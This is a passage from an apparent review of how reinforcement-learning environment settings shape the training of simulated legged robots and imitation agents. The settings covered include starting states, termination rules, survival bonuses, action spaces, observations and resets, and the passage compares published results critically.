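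The scores also decrease from top to bottom in the third column, where training and testing match. Reda and colleagues attribute this to harder learning, since a policy that starts from very different poses gathers experience from disconnected regions of the state space. But some random poses may also make a fall unavoidable, in which case even a perfect policy would score lower. Comparing the two policies within a row avoids this problem because both face the same starts.

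HalfCheetah is an exception. It never terminates, and the narrowly trained policy did slightly better than the matched one. Reda and colleagues suggest that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable enough to settle into similar poses after landing, whatever pose they start in. That fits HalfCheetah better than Ant, whose narrowly trained policy scored about half as much as the matched one.

The two Hopper rows for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1 are identical to the second decimal place in both columns. Separate averages over 10 runs would hardly ever agree so exactly, so one of the rows may be a copying error. The trend is clear without these rows. More importantly, the table omits tests of broadly trained policies on the default starts, so it doesn't show how much robustness lowers performance on the standard benchmark.

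The Isaac results suggest that training from varied starting states can help even when the test uses only one. Humanoid scored 24% lower when it trained from a single starting state, although it was also tested from a single state. The benefit of variety must come from the search during training, because the test did not reward handling varied starts. ANYmal, however, did slightly better with a single start. In PyBullet, broad starts slowed learning. The results may differ because the Isaac engineers chose a range that helped, while κ = 1 includes every angle a joint can reach.

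Training on a single goal multiplied AllegroHand's score by 3.6 but made ANYmal collapse. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the unshaped test also used AllegroHand's one training goal, the policy trained only on what the test measured, which could explain its gain.

More recently, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) varied the training terrain instead of the starting pose. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* compares 14 ways of choosing that terrain for five four-legged robots, using the same learner and five seeds per combination. One method drew terrain from the full range of difficulty, and another shrank every terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty. The table gives the success rates on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty.

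| Robot | Trained on the full range | Trained on easy terrain only |
|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| Go1 | 34.9% | 61.6% |
| Go2 | 20.0% | 33.2% |
| Barkour | 20.9% | 59.5% |
| Spot | 14.9% | 14.1% |

Training on easy terrain nearly tripled Barkour's success rate but made little difference to Spot's. On Go1, it matched a curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step (61.6% against 62.3%), but it fell 7.2 points behind on stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that neither method had trained on. One method averaged 70.3% on the W01-TEK with a standard deviation of 26.4 points across seeds, so single numbers like those in the Isaac table need caution.

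### Falls and the survival bonus

Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per timestep, then left the bonus out of the test score to keep the comparison fair. The default of 1 did far better than the other two. The walker got stuck falling forwards with no bonus, and balanced on the spot without stepping when the bonus was 5.

The bonus of 5 did not make standing the best possible behaviour. Among policies that never fall, a constant bonus adds the same amount to each, so a reliable walk still beats standing. What changes is how reliable the walk has to be. Suppose walking earns v more per step than standing, but carries a probability p of falling at each step. With a bonus of b, walking has the higher return only if

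$$p < \frac{v\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\, b}.$$

If v is 1 and γ is 0.99, a walker with a bonus of 1 can fall about once every 99 time steps and still do better than one that stands. With a bonus of 5, it can fall only about once every 495. The larger bonus therefore mainly makes the search harder, because at 60 decisions a second a beginner has to stay up for about 8 seconds on average, instead of 1.7, before walking is worth the risk.

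Without a bonus, an untrained walker loses little reward by falling, and toppling forwards immediately earns a small speed reward. Walking would earn much more, but the walker must first make many clumsy attempts.

Early termination had a large effect on two of the three Isaac tasks. Without it, AllegroHand scored zero and Humanoid's score fell by 91%. ANYmal scored −45 with it and −43 without it, although Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved training in all three tasks. The thesis repeats both the claim and the scores.

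The Humanoid result is easier to interpret than most because the test environment also lacks early termination. The policy that scored 705 trained without early termination, as in the test, while the policy that scored 7,554 trained with it. The lower score therefore doesn't come from counting rewards differently. The most likely explanation is that a good policy is harder to find without early termination, since an untrained humanoid spends much of each episode on the floor. However, the 705 policy trained on the shaped reward, which might have favoured some fallen posture when falling didn't end the episode. Knowing what the humanoid did would help to separate the two explanations.

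The results for Hopper were different. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, removed forced termination from the Gym version and trained several algorithms with 30 seeds. SAC and ALM earned about the same returns as before, but MBPO struggled. The bonus for staying roughly upright may have compensated for the missing termination rule, if a fallen hopper no longer received it.

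Voelcker and colleagues tested whether termination explained why the same algorithms perform so differently on the DeepMind Control Suite's hopper, where SAC struggled and both ALM and MBPO earned no reward. Their results did not support that explanation. The Control Suite version also has an extra joint and a reward limited to between 0 and 1, so the algorithms ranked differently on two benchmarks with the same name and apparently the same goal.

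### Actions and control frequency

In PyBullet, PD targets often led to faster early learning than torques, but final scores were lower for some bodies. The comparison changed more than the action space, because Reda and colleagues also doubled the exploration noise for most bodies to keep the PD policies from converging on standing still. For Walker2D, they instead relied on the early phase of broader starting poses, which lasted 180,000 steps at κ = 0.3. They also point out that the benchmarks' rewards and starting states were developed for torque control, which puts PD targets at a disadvantage.

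Peng and van de Panne found that PD targets led to higher final scores and faster learning than torques when a body imitates a reference motion. The reference already provides sensible joint angles, so the policy only has to adjust them. The better action space therefore depends partly on the reward.

Humanoid's unshaped score of 67 in Isaac may mean that walking was physically impossible rather than hard to learn. Humanoid's shaped actions are already torques, multiplied by a scaling factor, and the unshaped version leaves the factor out. Example code in Park's thesis sends the policy's output directly to the simulator as torque. If those outputs stay within the usual range of −1 to 1, each joint gets at most 1 newton-metre, far too little to hold up a human-sized body. ANYmal lost PD control and may also have lost strength in the same way, so its drop from −45 to −2,499 can't be attributed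 to the loss of PD control alone.

Strength matters in other experiments. Reda and colleagues describe a thesis in which Abdolhosseini multiplied the default torque limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits gave higher rewards, and below a certain threshold the body never walked.

Reda and colleagues also varied the action repeat. Walker2D and Hopper did best with no repeat, Ant with a repeat of 2, and Humanoid with 3 or 4. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive. The learner updated its networks once per decision, so a repeat of 4 also meant a quarter as many updates for the same amount of simulated time. Longer repeats would also have lengthened the discounting horizon. These differences therefore can't be attributed to reaction speed alone.

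### Observations

Several of the PyBullet observation tests found little effect.

| Change to the observations | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a gait clock | Hopper learned faster but reached a similar final score; HalfCheetah did not improve |
| Add joint positions in space | Humanoid learned faster but reached the same final score; almost no benefit for Walker2D |
| Remove foot-contact flags | Ant's final score fell; Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah were unaffected |
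| Replace the observations with features from a trained policy | Learning was as fast at first, but levelled off earlier |

Reda and colleagues estimated the gait clock's phase from a controller they had already trained. The clock therefore contained some information about a successful gait, but it still made little difference.

Their explanation for the contact result is less secure. They suggest that Ant needs the contact flags because it has six points of contact, more than the other bodies, with HalfCheetah at four. But their appendix lists four for Ant and six for HalfCheetah. If the appendix is right, HalfCheetah had the most contact flags and didn't need them.

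The result of the last test in the table surprised them, because features from trained networks are often useful in image recognition. They suggest that a trained policy's features describe the states visited when walking well, but poorly represent the unusual states a policy explores early in training.

Using raw simulator state in Isaac Gym reduced Humanoid's score to zero, a far larger effect than in PyBullet. It was also a much larger change, since it discarded the engineers' whole selection of features rather than adding or removing a few from a well-chosen set. The raw state contained all the information in the simulator, so a sufficiently large network could in principle have computed every feature the engineers had selected. The best achievable score was therefore no lower, and training must have failed to find a policy that reached it.

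### Settings that suit one algorithm

Reda and colleagues warn that their results come from simple benchmarks and a single algorithm. The choice of algorithm can matter a lot. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, Raffin (2025) investigated why PPO quickly learned to walk with a four-legged Unitree A1 simulated in Isaac, while SAC, a popular off-policy algorithm, did not improve however long it trained.

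The policy output joint offsets from a default pose, and the environment allowed values from −100 to 100. With the task's scaling factor of 0.25, a joint offset could reach 25 radians (1,432 degrees), or about four full turns. PPO used little of this range. Its first random outputs mostly fell between −3 and 3, and even after training fewer than 0.1% were beyond ±5. SAC scales its outputs to the range the environment declares, so the robot made huge random movements from the start.

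When Raffin cut the action range to 3% of its original size, SAC began to learn. SAC solved the task after he also changed its network and reduced its initial exploration, although it was still slower and slightly worse than PPO. Ablating the action limits would probably have had almost no effect on PPO and a decisive effect on SAC.

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, traced SAC's difficulties on rough terrain to three problems. The action limits were badly matched to the robots, SAC treated time limits as falls, and reward information spread too slowly through its value estimates. They derived the action limits from each robot's joints, started with small movements around the default pose, corrected the time-limit error, and used rewards from several steps in each update. SAC then matched PPO across seven legged robots without changing the reward functions.

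This agrees with Reda and colleagues, who found that TD3 improves when it bootstraps at time limits. The new evidence is less specific because the published learning curves compare PPO with SAC after all the corrections were applied together. The two learners also used different discount factors, 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for SAC, so falls carried less weight in SAC's objective even though the reward formulas were the same. Sabatini and colleagues add that high scores on one humanoid, the Unitree G1, did not always come with natural movement.

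### Several local optima

Removing one component at a time measures each component's effect only when all the others are present. Park and colleagues also trained policies with different combinations of shaped and unshaped components. With six components, there are 64 possible combinations.

They then simulated a designer who improves one component at a time. The designer tries the human-made version of the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and repeats the cycle until the score stops rising. In all three tasks, this search would get stuck at some combinations that scored below the best one. These combinations are *local optima*, where changing any single component lowers the score but changing several together could raise it. The local optima differed from one another in at least two components and sometimes in four.

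Early termination and the survival bonus keep a body upright only when used together. If the reward consists mostly of penalties, a designer who tests early termination alone might reject it, even though it would help alongside the bonus.

Noise can also create local optima. If the 64 scores were purely random, each combination would have a one-in-seven chance of beating its six neighbours, so about nine would be local optima on average. The differences in the Isaac table are often far too large to come from noise alone, but without repeated runs it is unclear how many of the local optima are real.

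The ablation table also shows that a single change sometimes improved on the engineers' own design. Two such changes improved ANYmal's score slightly, and one greatly improved AllegroHand's. Humanoid was the only environment where every replacement made the score worse.

Park and colleagues conclude that designers should optimise all the components together, though in their own trial an automated designer handled single components well and did much worse on pairs. Later work by Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, partly supports that conclusion. They searched for observations and rewards automatically, then retrained the best designs with 10 seeds. On a maze-like task with several ordered steps, searching over rewards alone reached 1% success and searching over both reached 85%. But on a task where a robot arm follows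 a moving target, searching over rewards alone reached 70%, searching over both reached 45%, and searching over observations alone failed completely. Joint search avoided the worst failures, but with a fixed number of attempts it could still do worse than searching over the right component alone.

### Benchmarks without the shaping

Park and colleagues want researchers to test algorithms on unshaped environments and use the human-designed versions as baselines, because a high score on a benchmark that people have shaped doesn't show how much work a new robot or task would need. They released unshaped versions of the Isaac tasks and software that lets a program rewrite the reward, observations, actions and other components. They expect existing algorithms to fail on these tasks, so researchers would have to automate the shaping or build better algorithms.

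They also ask authors to distinguish *modelling*, which describes the robot, its surroundings and the task, from *shaping*, which changes that description to make learning easier. Papers usually report the final environment without a procedure that someone could repeat for another robot, so readers can't tell which settings describe the problem and which were part of the solution.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) finds that, in Atari games, ending an episode whenever the player loses a life can strongly affect performance. Two common libraries leave this option off by default and two others turn it on. Researchers can therefore report results on the same game, with the same reward, after training under different termination rules, and even a simple difference like this can be hard to trace.

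But the line between modelling and shaping is not always clear. A torque limit may describe a real motor, but it also rules out some gaits. Many legged robots run PD controllers onboard, so replacing PD targets with raw torques can make the simulation less realistic as well as less shaped. Ending an episode when the robot falls is shaping if the robot could get up and continue, but closer to modelling if the fall would break it.

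The proposal also needs a true objective to score the policies. Park and colleagues acknowledge that writing one down is difficult and assume that someone has already done it. Walking and running tasks often lack such an objective. A test that measured only forward speed would score a humanoid sliding along on its hips as highly as one running at the same speed, so a designer who wanted it to run would have to add a requirement for upright posture back somewhere.

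## Experiments on a single design choice

Studies of a single choice often describe how the body moved, whereas the whole-environment ablations gave one score per change and seldom did so. These descriptions make it easier to tell whether the choice changed the objective or only made a good policy easier to find.

### Learning a backflip from the middle

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to reproduce short motion clips, including walks, cartwheels and backflips. At every step, the reward measured how closely the character matched the clip. Joint angles had 65% of the weight, hand and foot positions 15%, and joint velocities and the centre of mass 10% each.

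Two settings outside the reward also mattered. The first, which the paper calls *reference state initialization*, started each episode at a random point in the clip, with the character already in that pose and moving at the clip's speed. The second ended an episode early if parts such as the torso or head touched the ground, and the character received no further reward. Peng and colleagues removed each setting in turn. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

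| Training | Walk | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings | 0.980 | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 |
| Fixed start, ends on a fall | 0.981 | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 |
| Mid-clip starts, no early termination | 0.974 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 |

On the backflip, the character trained from a fixed start never flipped. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which scored 0.730, compared with 0.791 for the flip. The reward barely distinguished the two behaviors, and the starting states determined which one the character learned.

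A beginner that always starts from standing has to jump hard, rotate fully and land before a flip earns more than a hop. Suppose a good flip returns 0.791, a hop 0.730, and a failed flip half as much as a hop. Attempting flips then gives a higher average return than hopping only if the character lands more than about 86% of them. A beginner lands almost none, so it learns from its early attempts not to jump.

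Mid-clip starts let the character learn to land before it learns to jump, because some episodes begin with it upside down and already rotating. As its landings improve, the estimated value of those mid-air states rises, and a jump that leads to them becomes worth attempting.

All the tests began from the same fixed state and used the same reward, so the mid-clip starts made the search easier without changing what counted as success. These starts still conveyed what the designer wanted, and Peng and colleagues describe them as another channel, besides the reward, through which the learner gets information from the clip.

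Removing early termination cut the three acrobatic scores by more than half. The characters fell over and imitated the motion on the ground. Every term in the imitation reward is positive, so a fallen character keeps receiving reward as long as its joints move roughly as they do in the clip. Early termination removes that reward, which changes the training objective.

Early termination also helped the learner find better motions. The tests kept counting reward after a fall, yet the policies trained with early termination still scored about twice as high. A better motion was therefore available to the learner trained without it, but that learner got stuck on the floor. Most of these numbers come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues report seeing the same behaviours in repeated runs.

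Starting states and fall rules hardly mattered for imitating walking, so testing only walking would have wrongly suggested that they make no difference to imitation in general.

### Starting on the floor

A year earlier, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) asked how complicated a policy the standard Gym tasks require in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. Their simplest policy was linear, with each motor torque computed as a weighted sum of the observed values plus a constant. It scored 3,651 on Hopper, compared with 3,668 for a published neural network, and 5,234 on the walker, compared with 5,594.

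These policies walked well from the usual start, but a small push made them fall, and they couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the benchmarks, which use narrow starting states and termination conditions "to shape the behavior". If a policy always starts upright and its episodes end when it falls, it only needs to work in states close to one gait.

They then built harder versions of the tasks. In some episodes the walker started lying on the ground, and the swimmer and Ant started facing in random directions. They also removed all the termination conditions and changed the reward for Hopper and the walker to

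$$r = v_x - 3\,|p_z - p_z^{\text{des}}| - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $p_z$ is the height of the torso, $p_z^{\text{des}}$ is the desired height and $a$ is the action. A torso 10 centimetres too low loses as much reward as slowing down by 0.3 metres per second. The old height limit had expressed a preference about posture outside the reward, and this term expresses a similar one inside it.

A robustness test pushed the hopper and walker for half a second and measured how far each travelled. It compared policies trained with termination, without termination but from narrow starts, and from varied starts. The policies trained from varied starts did best, although no policy was pushed in training. Comparing the second and third groups comes closest to isolating the effect of the starting states.

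The wider starts changed the objective in that the average return now included getting up. There may also be a trade-off with a linear policy, since it uses the same weights to get up and to walk. The linear walker learned both, but its gait was less efficient than that of richer policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues also changed masses and motor strength in the new tasks, so we can't tell from the scores how much walking performance it gave up. Reda and colleagues later varied the starts alone and found the same gain in robustness, but slower learning.

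Starting episodes from fallen poses is now a standard way to train legged robots to recover. *ReLoco* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk and get up again, starts half of its simulated robots at random points in get-up motions, from lying down to nearly upright. The other half start from a library of walking and recovery motions. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) also mixes fallen poses with starts from reference motions, so that one policy learns both martial arts and recovery. It generates the fallen poses by switching off the motors and letting the robot collapse, with random friction at the contacts.

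Starting episodes with the robot on the ground restricts the choice of termination rule. *Learning to Recover* (2025) drops a limp robot with wheels on its legs from 1.1 metres, lets it settle for two seconds, and then gives the policy four seconds with no early termination. A rule that ended the episode whenever the trunk touched the ground would stop most of these episodes before the robot could try to recover.

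The starting state also has to suit the command. A robot commanded to run fast from a standstill may lurch and fall before it learns anything useful. *HuMBLE* (2026) therefore picks a starting pose from a recorded movement at about the commanded speed. This makes a good policy easier to find without changing the commands the robot receives.

### Working backwards from the goal

When the only reward comes at the end of a task, the designer can start the learner near the end. Florensa, Held and colleagues automated this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In two of their tasks, a simulated robot arm had to place a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock, and it earned a reward only for finishing.

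The designer supplied one state in which the task was already complete. The program reset the arm to that state, took 50 random actions, and used the states it passed through as new starting points. After some training, it kept the starting points from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. It then took random actions from those to reach starting points slightly further from the completed state, and repeated the process.

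For comparison, Florensa and colleagues trained the same algorithm from starts spread evenly over the positions near the goal. It succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only from positions where the task was nearly done. The reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant positions.

Starting from a wide range of positions was therefore not enough, even though the large samples used to approximate an even spread had the ring already on the peg in 14% of cases and the key somewhere inside the keyhole in 22%. The learner needed practice concentrated on starts from which it sometimes succeeded.

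The tests used the original distribution of starting states and the original reward, so the method changed the search for a policy but not the objective. Using an extra reward for getting closer to the goal instead of the method made little difference in the ring task and did considerable harm in the key task, where moving straight towards the goal is often a mistake.

*Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a real four-legged robot called Jumper. Simulated robots start at different stages of a jump: standing or squatting, in flight, just before touchdown, or after landing. The equations for a thrown object give the position and speed of a body in flight, so no recorded jump is needed. Early in training, the standing robots mostly start in a deep squat, and the range of starting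 postures widens as they improve. The trained robot jumped 1.25 metres forward and about a metre up.

Earlier work on jumping robots rewarded squatting before take-off. Olsen and colleagues say that their starting states make this reward unnecessary. If so, a designer can move the same hint about technique from the reward to the reset distribution, which shortens the reward function without reducing the guidance supplied. The evidence for this is indirect, because they didn't train a version without the special starts and they also added both a reward based on the predicted height or landing point and rules that end the episode if the robot fails to jump.

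### What a free reset conceals

All these methods depend on a simulator that can place a body in any pose without human effort. Somebody has to pick up a real robot and put it back. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary training resets the world every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes. They think a person could reasonably intervene once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours or days.

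*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of less frequent resets. Simulated robot arms put objects on plates and other receptacles, with four tasks sharing each scene. The policies were two large pre-trained networks, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each task lasted 80 steps, and without a reset the next task began with the objects where the last one had left them.

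| Steps between resets in training | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 65% |
| 320 | 37% | 25% |
| 2,560 | 0% | 2% |

During training, objects drifted across the table and eventually out of reach, after which no action could earn a reward. When Wu and colleagues added a script that reset the scene whenever an object left the reachable area, SpatialVLA's success rate rose from 14% to 64%. Testing always began from freshly arranged scenes, so the definition of success stayed the same and the lower score without the script reflects a harder search during training.

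In one of the paper's comparisons, each model was trained for 2.9 million steps. Resetting every 80 steps means 36,250 resets per model, which would take a person about 600 hours by hand at one minute each.

Some of the resetting is easy to automate. Returning only the arm to its usual pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when scene resets came every 320 steps. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had the same problem with a small real arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. The policy for placing the cube worked when they ran it alone, but failed all five times when each attempt began where the last had ended. Returning the arm to its home pose between attempts fixed this. The policy was no longer learning, so the starting pose affected its performance rather than its training.

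Rare resets also have an advantage. Wu and colleagues found that policies trained with a reset every 320 steps coped better with unfamiliar layouts than policies trained with a reset every 80. Scenes left untidy between resets gave the policies a wider range of starting states, much as the deliberately varied starts did for the walker.

Legged robots are harder to reset than objects on a table because they fall. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) uses a second robot to protect a humanoid, detect its failures and reset it automatically. The second robot can't support a full-size humanoid, and people still had to design the training schedule for each task.

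Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested how much simulated bodies depend on resets. They removed every reset from five tasks, then added random resets with a chance of 1 in 100, 1,000 or 10,000 per step. They left Hopper out of this test because it can't get up after a fall, and they widened Ant's range of leg movement so that it could turn itself over.

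With the SAC algorithm, random resets improved the result by 201% on a task where a humanoid has to stand up and by 150% on Ant. With PPO, the gains were 13% and 34%. These percentages measure the margin over a policy that acts at random. They somewhat overstate the benefit of random resets, because Wan and colleagues took the best of the three reset rates.

A reset at a random moment contains no information about whether the body has fallen or is moving well, but it helped the search by freeing learners that had got stuck. In one run without resets, the humanoid spent a long time in a small range of low poses, although it was physically able to leave them.

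In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues changed the objective. They kept the usual fall limits, but each fall now subtracted 10 points, and the objective included reward earned after the reset. They compared the resulting policy with one from ordinary training, where a fall ends the episode, by running both for 10,000 steps under the new scoring.

With SAC, the humanoid trained under the new rule earned 8.01 per step and was reset about 164 times, or roughly once a second at the task's default of 0.015 seconds per action. The humanoid from ordinary training earned 6.16 per step and needed between one and two resets in total. Under ordinary termination, with γ at 0.99, a humanoid earning 8 per step would lose nearly 800 in discounted future reward by falling. The new rule's penalty was only 10, small enough to accept falls as part of running fast.

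The reset penalty mattered more than the speed did. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the SAC humanoid's resets dropped from 215 to about 2, while its reward before subtracting the penalty barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. A real humanoid would not survive a fall every second, so the penalty has to represent damage and labour that the simulator leaves out.

### PD targets with a motion to follow

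Peng and van de Panne compared action spaces using a two-legged figure, a raptor and a dog, all confined to a vertical plane. Each character had to imitate a reference motion, taken either from an existing simulated controller or from poses an animator set by hand. They trained separate policies to output torques, target joint velocities, PD targets or muscle activations. The table gives the final scores, out of a maximum of 1.

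| Motion | Torques | Target velocities | PD targets | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walk | 0.766 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| Biped march | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Biped run | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Raptor run, simulated reference | 0.727 | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| Raptor run, hand-made reference | 0.614 | 0.873 | 0.955 | 0.953 |
| Dog bound | 0.802 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.903 |
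| Dog rearing up | 0.815 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.874 |

PD targets came within 0.006 of the best score on every motion, and torques came last on five of the seven. The differences were small for the biped's march and run and much larger for the raptor and dog, which have about three times as many body parts. Learning was also fastest with PD targets on six motions according to the paper's table, but five according to its text.

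Only the muscle policies had their model constants tuned by a search program. Peng and van de Panne ran the search for each character and motion to set the muscle model's many constants, such as muscle length and maximum force, and each run took about 50 hours. The tuned muscles produced the most natural-looking movement, but the score didn't measure how natural the movement looked.

PD targets helped partly by making the search easier, but they also changed what the policy could do. A torque policy that decides 60 times a second applies a constant torque between decisions. A PD controller keeps correcting the joint between decisions, so it can react to a disturbance before the policy does. Peng and van de Panne also trained policies at 15, 30 and 120 decisions a second. Torque policies got worse more quickly than PD policies as decisions became less frequent, as one would expect if this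 fast correction mattered.

There are several reasons not to expect PD control to have the same advantage without a reference motion. One is that the reference supplies joint angles, which a PD policy only has to adjust, while a torque policy has to learn the torques that would produce them.

The task also required little planning. The discount factor was 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of ten decisions, or a sixth of a second. A policy can track a clip with such a short horizon because the clip already specifies the movements to follow. With a reward for forward speed, the policy has to discover which leg movements increase reward several steps later, and using joint angles instead of torques as actions doesn't tell it which angles to choose.

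Standing still is a poor strategy in imitation tasks because the reference motion soon changes pose. In the PyBullet tasks, which had no reference motion, PD policies could get stuck holding a stance, and some had lower final scores than torque policies.

An action space can interact with a termination rule. The dog's torque policy, for example, jittered unnaturally but did surprisingly well on bumpy ground. Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter kept the dog's trunk from resting on the ground long enough to count as a fall. If so, part of the policy's score came from a gap in the fall rule rather than from better balance.

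### Strength and range of movement

Olsen and colleagues capped motor torque at 18 newton-metres in their experiments with Jumper for safety. They found the maximum practical jump height under this cap by using a pre-programmed squat and jump that pushed the motors to the limit. This jump reached 1.075 metres, and the learned policy reached 1.01 metres, or 94% of that height.

In simulation, the robot's estimated maximum jump height was 1.42 metres with the motors' full 24.8 newton-metres of torque, stiffer PD controllers and a looser safety filter. All three settings changed together, so the extra height can't be attributed to torque alone. But the original settings made a 1.42-metre jump impossible under any reward, and in that way they changed the objective.

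Motor strength can affect style as well as height. Rajeswaran and colleagues reduced the torque available to some of their simulated bodies, or made the bodies heavier, because strong motors made most tasks easy to solve. They report that the weaker bodies moved more realistically, but they give no measurement of realism, and they made these changes together with the new starts and rewards.

Olsen and colleagues also gave Jumper different action ranges for different tasks. For walking, the policy could move each motor's target up to 60 degrees from its default position. For jumping, the motors that swing the legs sideways had a range of 15 degrees, while those that bend and extend the legs had 90. A PD controller applies more torque when the target is further from the motor's current position, so the 90-degree range let the policy command more torque for take-off.

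The narrow sideways range discourages the legs from splaying. A designer could have used reward terms to encourage a powerful push and penalize sideways movement, but here these preferences are two numbers in the definition of the action space. They probably helped the search by guiding exploration, and they also restrict the final policy, which can't choose targets outside the allowed ranges.

### What the policy senses

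In vertical jumping, a robot standing ready to jump can look exactly like one that has just landed, but it should jump in the first case and stay put in the second. Olsen and colleagues therefore gave Jumper's policy a signal in its observations showing whether it has an order to jump, so that even a policy without memory can tell the two situations apart.

Kim and Ha (2021) studied different sets of observations for robots and built an algorithm that searches for the best set. Wolgast and Nieße (2025), who work on power grids, cite this work in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* as evidence that some additional observations help while others can reduce performance. A sufficiently flexible policy could learn to ignore a useless input, so any harm from adding one should come from making a good policy harder to find.

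Wan and colleagues provide an unusually clean test of an observation's format. Their swimmer is a chain of segments that moves by undulating, like a snake, and its observations include the angle of its front segment. Without resets, this angle was unbounded. In one run it drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within a million steps, so the network kept receiving new values. Subtracting the full turns would not have changed the body's physical position.

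They then converted the observed angles to lie between −π and π and changed nothing else. The reward, the physics and the best possible behaviour stayed the same, so any change in performance had to come from the search for a policy. The margin over a random policy rose by 347% with the TD3 algorithm, 1,027% with SAC and 1,608% with DDPG. The starting margins were low, which inflates the percentages, but all three increases were statistically significant.

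Random resets had produced gains of 465% with TD3, 1,384% with SAC and 370% with DDPG on the same task. The resets had kept the angle close to its starting value, which is roughly what the conversion did directly. Much of the swimmer's apparent need for resets therefore came from how its designer had represented an angle.

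## Tests that remove the reward or the termination signal

One way to measure how much an agent learns from a termination rule is to remove all task information from the reward. Anything the agent still learns must then come from the termination rule, the physics or the other settings. Most of these tests come from research on *reward learning*, in which a program infers the reward from demonstrations or human judgements instead of being given a formula. Researchers there need to know whether an agent would have succeeded without the inferred reward.

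### A hopper trained on a constant reward

The imitation methods described earlier, known as adversarial imitation learning, reward the learner using a classifier called the *discriminator*. For each move, it outputs D, the estimated probability that the move came from the expert. The reward formula that can never go negative is −log(1 − D).

Kostrikov and colleagues tested a learner on Hopper with an untrained discriminator. The discriminator output 0.5 for every move, so the learner received the same reward, about 0.69, at every step. The learner had no demonstrations, but it still scored around 1,000 on Hopper's ordinary reward, about a third of the expert's score.

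The constant acted as a survival bonus. With γ at 0.99, a hopper that fell but would otherwise have stayed up forever lost about 69 in future reward.

A hopper would also score 1,000 by standing still, because Hopper's own survival bonus gives 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps. An expert moving at 2 metres per second scores about 3,000. The hopper in the test may therefore have learned only to stay upright. But a hopper that moved at 1 metre per second and fell after 500 steps would get the same score, and Kostrikov and colleagues don't describe the movement. The test shows that the termination rule and a positive reward can produce a third of the expert's score, but it doesn't establish that they can produce hopping.

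The untrained discriminator also led to better results than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions. This is partly because Kostrikov and colleagues, following earlier work, kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive when it has the full demonstrations. Even so, a researcher whose imitation method scored 1,000 on Hopper could not assume that the demonstrations had contributed to the score.

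### Tasks that end in success

If success ends the episode, rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to put off finishing, as the looping agent did in the earlier three-state example. The discriminator's output there, D, depends on how often the expert and the agent make each move. The move from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the looping agent's moves, so D is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the looping agent's, so D is 2/3. The paper's rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 use base-10 logarithms, and natural logarithms would give 0.69 and 1.10. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the best path stays the same.

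The direct path earns more than the loop only if

$$r_{1\to 2} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_{2\to \text{goal}}.$$

With γ at 0.99, the expert's path would be the better of the two only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last, but it is 63%. At that ratio, the expert's path is better only with γ below about 0.73, which gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead.

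Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extended the argument to demonstrations of any length. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert action and none for any other. An agent can copy the expert until just before the goal, then alternate between expert and other actions forever. This yields at least as much return as finishing when the discount factor γ is 0.618 or higher, as it nearly always is in practice.

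They also ran the reverse of the Hopper test, giving the agent a constant reward of log 0.5 (about −0.69) per step in five small grid worlds, again without demonstrations. The table compares its success rate with those of three methods that learned from demonstrations. Each rate comes from 60 trials, 20 for each of three random seeds.

| Task | What ends the episode | Constant negative reward | Learned negative reward | Learned absorbing-state reward | Learned reward of either sign |
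|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching a goal behind a locked door | 25% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, though only the red one counts | 38% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
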